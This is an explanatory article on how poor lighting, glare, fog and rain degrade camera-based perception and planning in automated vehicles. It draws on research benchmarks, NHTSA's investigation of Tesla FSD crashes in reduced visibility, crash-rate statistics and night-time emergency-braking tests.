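# Lighting, learned perception and driving decisions: how robustness is measured and assured in automated vehicles

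## How light reaches a driving decision

In an automated vehicle, software controls steering, acceleration and braking for some or all of a journey. In a car with driver assistance, a person remains responsible and must be ready to take over. A driverless vehicle has no such person, and its developer instead restricts it to the roads, speeds, light and weather it is meant to handle, called its operational design domain (ODD). Most systems of either kind depend heavily on cameras. Software converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and uses it to plan the next few seconds of driving.

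Those numbers depend on the light as well as on the road. Nightfall, glare, fog or rain can change them even when every lane, kerb and pedestrian stays in place, which engineers call an appearance shift. A plan based on the changed numbers may be unsafe, and crashes in poor visibility have already led to a US federal investigation of Tesla. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes how such errors start at the sensor, how each later stage treats its input as more certain than it is, and how the harm appears only when the car moves.

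### From the scene to the image file

Light passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters to the image sensor, where each pixel collects photons during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures of the same wall give slightly different counts. For a pixel that collects N photons, the ratio of signal to this random noise is √N. If a patch of pavement delivers 10,000 photons to a pixel by day and 100 at night, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. The sensor also adds its own noise.

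A longer exposure collects more light, but *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) explains that motion blur grows in direct proportion to exposure time, while the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with its square root. Doubling the exposure therefore improves the ratio by about 41 per cent and doubles the blur. A car at 50 km/h moves 14 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Long exposures also saturate the bright parts of the picture, because a full pixel gives the same maximum value however much more light reaches it.

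Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a camera can record in one picture. Iqbal and colleagues put the automotive requirement at 120 decibels or more, a ratio of at least a million to one, because a bright sky and a deeply shadowed road often appear in the same picture. Cameras can reach this range by combining exposures of different lengths. However, LED traffic signals and brake lights flash on and off too fast for people to notice, and a short exposure can fall between flashes and record a lit signal as dark. Newer automotive sensors include a correction for this.

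The image signal processor then fills in missing colours, suppresses noise and adjusts brightness. It also compresses the data from roughly 24-bit measurements to 8 bits, or 256 levels, according to *RAWDet-7* (2026), a dataset of unprocessed camera images. Manufacturers have generally tuned this processing for human eyes. Lin and colleagues found that traditional measures of image quality correlated poorly with the performance of computer vision on the same images. The automotive image-quality standard from IEEE (2025), the engineering association, covers dynamic range, flare, flicker, noise and contrast, which are all properties of the camera. When a supplier cites tests of these properties, they do not measure how well a network detects pedestrians in the resulting images.

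### What darkness, glare, fog and water do

In darkness, fewer photons reach the camera, so the image becomes noisier and faint edges are lost in the noise. Beyond the headlamp beam, a dark coat and a dark road may differ by only a few counts. Low sun saturates the pixels around it, scatters inside the lens to create a pale haze across the image, and drives the automatic exposure down until shadows turn black. Oncoming headlamps have similar but smaller effects at night, often right beside the place where a pedestrian would step out.

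Fog adds scattered light to the view and reduces contrast with distance. In the standard model, the fraction of contrast that remains is e^(−βd), where d is distance and β describes the density of the fog. When visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 30 m away keeps about 40 per cent of their contrast and one 60 m away about 17 per cent. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, reflecting the car's own headlights forward instead of back to the camera. This darkens the surface and hides lane markings. Other vehicles' lamps also reflect off the road, creating long bright streaks that do not correspond to physical objects.

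Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, compared several of these conditions at the US standards institute NIST. They ran five off-the-shelf object detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign, varying cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun. Dense fog and low sun impaired the detectors most. However, the lowest sun setting in the main sweep was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the low-sun result reflects the effect of darkness more than glare.

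Lidar and radar fill some of the gaps, although neither can tell a red traffic light from a green one. A camera relies on light from the scene, whereas lidar sends out laser light and measures distance from the returning signal. Lidar therefore works in complete darkness, but Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that fog, rain and snow scatter its beam and make its measurements sparser. Radar measures distance with radio waves and also measures speed directly. It is largely unaffected by poor light and works well in bad weather, but reflections can create ghost targets. According to a review of earlier work in *ObsDriveBench* (2026), radar also gives only coarse information about shape.

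Simulation can exaggerate how much these sensors help. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), bad weather in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar remain idealised. A combined system that drives well in CARLA's fog therefore had lidar and radar working almost as they would in clear air, unless the researchers added the degradation themselves.

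### From the image to the controls

The part of the network that turns the image into a representation is the encoder, or backbone. The part that turns the representation into a path, speed or steering command is the planner. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, write the whole mapping in one line:

T = f(Φ(I), s)

Here, I is the set of camera images, Φ is the encoder, s represents other inputs such as the car's current speed, f is the planner, and T is the planned path, a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. The encoder's output, Φ(I), is a grid much coarser than the image, and each cell holds a long list of numbers. Things such as pedestrians and kerbs correspond to patterns across many of these numbers, not necessarily to any single one.

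Planners use the grid in different ways. A regression planner computes one path directly. A diffusion planner starts with noisy paths and refines them in steps, while a scoring planner rates a large set of candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers call the complete mapping from sensor input to planned motion the driving policy.

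Older designs turn images into a path using separate modules for tasks such as detecting objects and predicting their movements, and an engineer can inspect what passes between the modules. End-to-end driving trains the encoder and planner together on the driving task. If the encoder's representation shifts in the dark, there may be no explicit list of detected objects where an engineer could see the error.

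### Why the representation changes with the light

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce its average error over a collection of recorded drives. If nine frames in ten come from daylight, a feature that works by day and fails by night still lowers the average error, so training keeps it. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, found that several widely used datasets include night and rain, but fewer document fog, snow, glare or wet-road reflections. It warns that test results on such data may understate the risk in those less documented conditions.

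Texture and colour are features of this kind. Grey asphalt with crisp white lines reliably indicates the drivable road until rain or sodium lamps change how it looks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to restyle real street scenes while keeping their geometry nearly fixed, and the planners they tested drove worse. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance on texture. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because restyling changes colour, contrast and texture together. Concern about over-reliance on texture is one reason to use a frozen foundation encoder, a large general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed while the planner learns.

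A third cause is the way networks rescale their inputs, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both taken from the training images. In an invented example, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the training images have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22. By day, a coat has a brightness of 0.60 and the road 0.35, so they differ by 1.1 after rescaling. At night, the coat is at 0.10 and the road at 0.06, and the difference is 0.18. The edge is still there, but it is about a sixth as strong as those the later layers were trained on. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, does the same rescaling inside the network with averages that stay fixed after training. Layer normalisation, usual in transformer networks, computes new averages for each input and so partly adapts to changes in brightness.

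In that example the image contains the information, but the encoder processes it incorrectly. If the coat and the road are both lost in sensor noise, or both saturate beside a headlamp, no later computation on that frame can separate them, so retraining will not help. The remedy has to be more light, a better camera, another sensor, earlier frames or a lower speed.

Image processing sits between the two cases, because it can discard information that the sensor did capture. *Dark-ISP* (2025) attributes substantial loss in low light to the reduction in bit depth. *ILLRAW* (2026), however, observes that the processor's brightness adjustments help detection by spreading out the crowded dark values, and that raw values bunched together can still hold useful information. *RAWDet-7* reports competitive detection from raw data with few bits, given suitable scaling. This suggests that detection depends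 on the placement of the available levels as well as their number.

When a network misses a pedestrian, one practical check is to run a retrained encoder on the same image file. If the retrained encoder finds the pedestrian, the file contained the necessary information. A second miss is less conclusive, because both networks may share a weakness.

### What should change at night

An encoder's output should change with some differences in light. Brake lamps and traffic signals are themselves light, and a representation that ignored all such differences could not distinguish red from green. The output should also reflect the weather, which affects how a vehicle should be driven. Vassilev and colleagues give a stopping distance of about 26 m for a human driver at 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt and about 51 m on a wet surface with a third of the grip. A planner that receives no information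 about the rain cannot allow for the difference. Rain should not change the estimated position of a pedestrian, but it may well lower the suitable speed.

Tests do not always reflect this distinction. Wang, Zhou and colleagues keep the human driver's recorded path as the reference in every restyled version of a scene, including heavy rain and heavy snow. This is a sound way to isolate perception errors, but a planner that sensibly slowed for the snow would not score any better for it.

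In an illustrative example of how position, time and speed interact, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) detects a pedestrian 30 m ahead. It begins braking 0.5 s later at 7 m/s², a realistic rate on dry asphalt.

- Distance before braking: 13.89 × 0.5 = 6.9 m
- Braking distance: 13.89² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8 m
- Total: about 21 m, which leaves 9 m to spare

If poor light delays stable detection by 0.8 s, the car covers another 11.1 m at full speed and has only 11.94 m left when braking begins. Its speed at the pedestrian is √(13.89² − 2 × 7 × 11.94) = 5.1 m/s, or about 18 km/h. The car needs 31.8 m to stop and has 30 m. Even this small shortfall leads to a substantial impact, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At an initial speed of 45 km/h, the car would stop in about 27 m despite the same delay.

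The 0.8 s delay is an assumption, and detection also has to be stable, because confidence can rise and then fall as the car approaches. In one simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, a car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance on a rainy night. The detectors' average confidence climbed to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and passed the required 0.75 only about 12.5 m from the sign, but the car needed 25.55 m to stop. The ambulance caused most of the delay, since confidence passed the threshold at around 13.5 m even in clear daylight with the sign similarly hidden. The wet night delayed detection by about another metre and made confidence waver, which could make a car start to brake and then release the brakes.

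### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the system recorded sensor data and compares its plan with what a human driver did, or checks the plan against the known scene, without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the system's commands move a real or simulated car and so change what the camera records next. Small errors can then accumulate, but the system can also correct them. An open-loop test on a single frame can reveal a missed pedestrian, but not whether the miss lasted 0.1 s or, as in the example, 0.8 s.

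The oldest open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven planners and found no significant correlation between the two. It also cites an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration. Such a planner would pass any test of robustness to darkness because it has no camera input.

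The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) scores a plan by nine checks on its consequences instead of by distance. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) defines the checks as follows.

| Check | Role | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplier | 0, ½, 1 |
| Stays on drivable area | Multiplier | 0, 1 |
| Correct driving direction | Multiplier | 0, ½, 1 |
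| Obeys traffic lights | Multiplier | 0, 1 |
| Progress along the route | Weight 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Safe time to collision | Weight 5 | 0, 1 |
| Lane keeping | Weight 2 | 0, 1 |
| Comfort, given the preceding motion | Weight 2 | 0, 1 |
| Extended comfort | Weight 2 | 0, 1 |

The score is the product of the four multipliers and the weighted average of the other five. A plan that earns 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.94, which researchers usually report as 94. A full-penalty collision reduces the score to zero. The formula ignores a violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by swerving briefly round a parked van.

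Researchers can apply the EPDMS scoring formula in different kinds of tests. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recorded drives, as open-loop. The second version, which uses EPDMS, is closer to closed-loop. After scoring the first four-second plan, it presents artificial camera views from nearby positions and gives most weight to those closest to where the plan would have left the car. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is fully closed-loop.

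Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found that a reduced version of EPDMS in the two-stage test accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that the older, shorter form of the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results, though they tested only eight planners. The collision check alone had a correlation of 0.45. The planner with the best collision record came third in the open-loop ranking and fifth in the closed-loop one, largely because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. A system that drives more cautiously in the dark could lose points for the same reason.

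A larger limitation for questions about light is that the 83 planners received the true positions of other road users and no camera images, so the close agreement concerns planning after perception has succeeded. Cao and colleagues also removed scenes with significant lens flare or water droplets before building the artificial views.

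## Crashes, investigations and night-time braking tests

Cao and colleagues removed lens flare and water droplets before building their artificial views, but both occur on public roads. Since October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) behaves in such conditions. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, relying on cameras alone.

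### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving to NHTSA. Four such reports led the agency to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each crash involved a Tesla that had FSD engaged and had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another of the crashes caused an injury. Krisher (2024), in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, reported that the fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 and involved a 2021 Model Y.

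The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and lasted 17 months. When it ended in March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency lists the manufacturer as its source for two of the crashes, standing-order reports or the news media for the other seven, and owner complaints for none.

According to NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the cameras lost much of their view. FSD's degradation detection system, which should recognise this and warn the driver, then either missed the problem or raised an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, again with no alert or one that left the driver too little time. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

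Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, a trade-press article strongly critical of Tesla, applies the finding about lost vehicles to the crashes in general. NHTSA seems to apply it only to the crashes revealed in Tesla's replies. The finding does not fit the Arizona crash, because the person killed was a pedestrian.

A hypothetical example shows why a late alert helps so little. A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) warns its driver two seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to understand the warning and press the brake, which leaves 13.9 m to stop. Braking at 7 m/s², the car still hits the vehicle at √(27.8² − 2 × 7 × 13.9) = 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. With four more seconds of warning, the driver could have stopped with room to spare.

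In October 2024, NHTSA suspected that FSD's controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026, it suspected instead that the degradation detector failed to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver. The second defect is probably easier to establish, because investigators would only have to show that FSD should have recognised how little its cameras were recording, not that it should have detected a car through the glare. But such a finding would provide little evidence about how well FSD perceives or plans in bad light.

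The investigation also provides little evidence about ordinary darkness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the first set of questions to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility conditions" to circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. A Tesla's failure to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing on a clear night might therefore fall outside the investigation.

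In the same letter, NHTSA said drivers might not have known that they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. The operator of a driverless fleet can keep its cars parked in fog, but an FSD owner has to judge alone whether the light and weather suit the system, which requires knowing its limits.

### Tesla's update and the missing crashes

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its degradation detector at that time. On 27 June 2024 it submitted its standing-order report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023, and the next day it started work on an update to the detector. NHTSA gives both dates but does not claim that the report prompted the update. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

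Tesla reviewed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had been running it. An earlier alert would have given those drivers a chance to take over, but it would not have restored the cameras' view. The estimate comes from the company whose product is under investigation, and there is no public account of its method. In the other six crashes, the updated detector might also have missed the conditions or recognised them too late, or Tesla may have had too little data to judge. These possibilities would call for different fixes.

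There may be more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) also concerns an audit of numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office wrote to the agency that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing. If this happens often, some of the most severe crashes will be missing from the reports.

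### The engineering analysis

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or presses for a recall. The investigation expanded to 3,203,754 vehicles, with model years now running to 2026. In its opening summary, NHTSA (2026) extended its concern to the degradation detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six more recent incidents for analysis, which it did not add to the nine.

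The agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July 2026. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), divide the sequence from bad light to crash into stages that can be timed. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. It must also give the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

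NHTSA asked for similar detail on two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants the size of the training and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. The agency also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any trade-offs the company observed. The concern is that raising the alarm threshold would reduce needless slowdowns but cause the system to miss more cases of real degradation.

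A detector can also work correctly and still fail to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and requested any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. It also listed 15 public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether each implied more capability than the system has. They include a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed either statement would have little reason to take over in fog.

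The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the document's title.

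In messages that Electrek published, Musk defended the removal of radar, arguing that ordinary radar had come to add more noise than information and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still. His argument has some technical basis, since a car that brakes for an object radar has falsely detected endangers the traffic behind it, but radar also keeps working in fog. Whether radar would have helped in these nine crashes depends on how Tesla's software would have combined the radar and camera signals, which nobody outside the company can test.

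Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA are not public. When the company first replied, in December 2024, it asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. It said they explain in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility, and that competitors could use this information (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later reply has no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). In December 2025 Tesla made the same request for data on 22 reported incidents (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

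Responses to the July 2026 requests were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting (a camera-processing change that Tesla presents as a solution to glare) and details of individual crashes. Both dates have now passed. The documents NHTSA had published by August contain no defect finding or recall. According to Electrek, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

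Even a complete crash report may leave the cause open, because different faults can produce crashes that look the same from outside. Suppose a car drives into the back of a lorry in low sun. The glare may have saturated the pixels, so the image contained no lorry. The image may have shown the lorry, but the encoder produced a representation in which it did not stand out. Or the planner may have received a good representation and chosen a bad path. In each case, a timely warning might have let the driver prevent the crash, so the warning failed as well. NHTSA has asked for video and renderings of the planned path, which could help distinguish camera glare from a planning error. To find a fault in the encoder, investigators would have to rerun the network on the recorded images, and NHTSA did not ask for the network's internal representations in its July letter.

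### Crash rates by lighting

A crash rate cannot be calculated from nine crashes among three million vehicles, because nobody has published how far those vehicles drove with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by light or weather. With that mileage, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not how much more dangerous FSD is in fog than in clear air.

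Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, tried to work around the lack of mileage data by comparing about 2,100 crashes involving automated or driver-assistance systems with about 35,000 involving human drivers, matched by circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems did better than human drivers in most situations, but worse at dawn and dusk by a factor of 5.25, a figure widely cited as evidence that self-driving cars cannot cope with low light.

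The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is an odds ratio that also depends on when each group drives. It divides the ratio of dawn-or-dusk crashes to other crashes for automated vehicles by the same ratio for human drivers. If automated vehicles do 20 per cent of their driving at dawn and dusk and human drivers do 8 per cent, the odds ratio would be (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.92), or about 2.9, even if light made no difference to anyone's risk. Matching on other circumstances reduces this problem only to the extent that those circumstances also reflect when the vehicles drive.

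An automated vehicle can have a high odds ratio for crashes at dusk and still be safer than a human driver. If human drivers had four crashes per million miles in daylight and five at dusk, and automated vehicles with the same pattern of driving had one and four, the odds ratio would be (4 ÷ 1) ÷ (5 ÷ 4) = 3.2. The automated vehicles would be safer at both times, though their advantage would be much smaller at dusk. That would still matter to an engineer, because something in the system deteriorates as the light fades, but it would be wrong to tell a passenger that a human driver is safer at dusk.

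Reporting rules add a further distortion. Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report even minor collisions, whereas police records omit many small bumps between human drivers. If minor collisions happen at different times of day from serious crashes, this difference skews the comparison for reasons unrelated to perception. Many of the automated vehicles in those years also carried a test driver who could intervene. The dawn-and-dusk effect may still be real, since low sun and fast-changing exposure could plausibly cause trouble, and the finding justifies a study with proper mileage data.

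Driverless fleets can provide such data more easily because the operator knows where and when every mile was driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company that employs them, with human benchmarks, and found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. They broke the results down by crash type and severity, but not by lighting. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so a good record at night would not show that their cameras work well in the dark.

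In another Waymo study, *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) adjusted the human crash rate in San Francisco to the times of day at which Waymo's cars drove. The effect ranged from a 2 per cent decrease to a 16 per cent increase, depending on the severity of the crash. That is far too small to account for a 92 per cent difference, but it could easily hide a modest effect of lighting. Time of day is also only a rough measure of light, since 6 p.m. is dark in December and bright in June.

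### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Automatic emergency braking is a simpler case because the system does not have to plan a route. It detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. Millions of ordinary cars have it, so researchers can compare cars with and without it. Test organisations can also drive a car towards the same dummy in the same way under different lighting.

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino (2022) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared real crashes of cars with and without braking systems that could recognise pedestrians. Cars with these systems had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction was about a third in daylight, and about the same at dawn, at dusk or at night under artificial lighting. On dark roads without street lamps,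 Cicchino found no difference between the two groups.

This is probably the strongest road evidence that darkness stops a vision-based safety function from working, because it compares similar cars driven by a large number of ordinary drivers. However, the unlit crashes are only a subset of the data, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit. Unlit roads also tend to be faster, and Cicchino found no benefit at speed limits of 50 mph or more either. Some of the apparent effect of darkness may therefore be an effect of speed, which leaves less time to brake even when the system has detected the pedestrian.

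Engineers choose the speed on a test track, so they can separate its effect from that of darkness. In 2022, IIHS introduced night-time ratings for pedestrian braking, based on tests with one dummy that crosses the road and another that walks along its edge. The cars approach at 12 to 37 mph on an unlit track, once with low beams and once with high beams. Of the first 23 vehicles, four earned the top rating and four earned no credit. All 23 drove the same approaches in the same darkness, so the differences in rating come from the vehicles. The four top-rated vehicles show that existing technology could handle this test.

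In a later test, reported in January 2025, IIHS varied the pedestrian's clothing instead of the lighting. Three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, approached a dummy crossing the road at 25 mph in the dark. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run, while the Honda and the Mazda each struck it in more than 80 per cent of their runs. Reflective strips like those road workers wear did not help these two cars and seem to have made them perform worse.

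Reflective strips make a person easier for a human driver to notice, but they send headlamp light straight back to the car, so a camera image may contain only a few very bright bars on a black background, with no outline of a body. The bars may have saturated the sensor, or the network may have learned from too few examples of people dressed like that. IIHS could measure only whether the car slowed down, so its results don't identify the cause, and a test of three cars can't show how common the problem is. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a network will detect whatever a human can easily see.

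Euro NCAP, the European body that awards safety stars to new cars, has included night-time pedestrian tests since 2018. In its crossing tests, street lamps light the track and the car uses low beams. In its tests with a pedestrian walking along the road, there are no street lamps and the car uses high beams. The crossing tests therefore use the kind of lighting in which Cicchino found that the systems work. A good score in them is less informative about how a car on low beams would respond to someone stepping onto an unlit country road.

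A manufacturer may still sell a car that scores badly in these ratings. But in the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, makes emergency braking compulsory on nearly all new cars and light trucks. A car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy by day and in the dark. The darkness tests allow no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, roughly that of a full moon, and cover both low and high beams. Test speeds rise to 65 km/h in the most demanding scenario. With the half-second delay and braking rate of the earlier example, a car at that speed needs 9 m + 23.3 m, or about 32 m, to stop. It must recognise the dummy from at least that far away, by the light of its own headlamps.

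As issued, the standard applies from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued that parts of it were not achievable with available technology, and in January 2025 asked a federal appeals court to review it. The requirements and dates could therefore still change.

Standard 127 tests braking in ordinary darkness, which NHTSA's footnote excludes from the Tesla investigation. But the tests take place in clear weather, and the procedure rules out driving towards a low sun, so a car could pass them all and still be unable to see in the glare, fog and dust of the nine Tesla crashes.

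## Measuring change inside the network

Neither a track braking test nor a crash report shows whether a failure began in the image, the encoder or the planner. A developer with access to the network can examine the representation directly by running the encoder on the same scene in clear light and in the dark. Each run produces a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the representation drift.

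Plebe and Da Lio (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *On the Road with 16 Neurons*. Their networks compressed each simulated street scene into 128 numbers, with 16 reserved for cars and 16 for lane markings. They plotted all 128 for one scene under four kinds of lighting. Ideally, only the other 96 would have changed. In one network the car and lane numbers changed considerably, while in another, which also learned to predict the next frame, they hardly changed. Yet the first network outlined cars almost as well in dark or bad-weather scenes (an overlap score of 0.768, where 1 is a perfect outline) as in sunny ones (0.774). The comparison is loose because the plots cover one scene and the scores cover the whole dataset, but it suggests that a representation can change a good deal without losing the information it carries.

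### A large drift can be harmless

The usual measure of drift is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. In an invented example, a representation has only two numbers. The first measures the scene's overall brightness, and the second measures how strongly the image suggests an obstacle. The planner ignores the first number and brakes if the second is at least 0.50.

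| Image | Representation | Drift | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | (0.90, 0.55) | – | Brake |
| Dusk | (0.10, 0.55) | 0.80 | Brake |
| Light haze | (0.90, 0.48) | 0.07 | Continue |

Dusk produces more than eleven times as much drift as haze but does not change the car's decision. Haze moves the representation only slightly, but this takes it across the planner's threshold and causes a decision flip, in which the car no longer brakes.

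For small changes, calculus gives a general rule. If Δz is the change in the representation and ΔT the change in the plan, then

ΔT ≈ J Δz

where J is the planner's sensitivity, a table of how much each part of the plan changes per unit change in each number. Suppose the planner sets a speed of 12 − 10z₂ metres per second, where z₂ is the second number. Its sensitivity is 0 to the first number and −10 to the second. At dusk the speed changes by 0 × (−0.80) + (−10) × 0 = 0. In haze it changes by (−10) × (−0.07) = +0.7 m/s, so the car speeds up slightly as its view gets worse.

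For a single output such as speed, the size of the change is the length of the sensitivity vector times the size of the drift times the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so drift alone does not determine it. The angle matters a great deal in a real network because two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.04. Most random drift would therefore have little effect on any one output. But the effects of light are not random, and they may line up with a direction that the planner uses.

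The rule works best for regression planners, whose output varies smoothly. A scoring planner may keep the same path through a range of changes and then switch abruptly to another, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the scores of its candidate paths. A diffusion planner's plans will differ even without drift unless both runs start from the same random noise.

If the representation and the planner's other inputs stay exactly the same, the plan does too, so lighting alone can change the plan only if the representation drifts. But drift need not change the plan, as the dusk example shows. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the same asymmetry between two different networks, which can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations.

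### Other measures of change

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations. It ignores their lengths, so if darkness halved every number, the cosine distance would be zero. In the example, halving the clear-light representation would lower the second number to 0.275, and the car would not brake. Some encoders scale every representation to a length of 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance, so both rank images by drift in the same order.

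Many studies average the encoder's grid into a single list of numbers for the whole image, which can hide a change in a small part of it. If a pedestrian occupies 2 cells out of 1,000 and only those cells change, averaging makes the change 500 times smaller. To measure changes that affect pedestrians, a developer needs to compare the cells where the pedestrians are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a whole collection of scenes at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. In its usual, linear form it is

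CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In a study of lighting, each row of X would hold the representation of one scene in clear light, and the same row of Y would hold its representation in the dark. Researchers first subtract each column's average from its entries. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the scenes keep the same relations to one another, so two junctions with similar representations by day also have similar ones at night.

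Subtracting the averages removes any shift that all scenes share. If haze lowered the second number by 0.07 in every scene, CKA would remain exactly 1, but the car would no longer brake in scenes that had scored between 0.50 and 0.57. Rotating all the representations, or multiplying them all by the same factor, also leaves CKA unchanged. Ignoring these changes makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, whose numbers have no common order or scale, but much less sense when one fixed planner has to use both sets of numbers.

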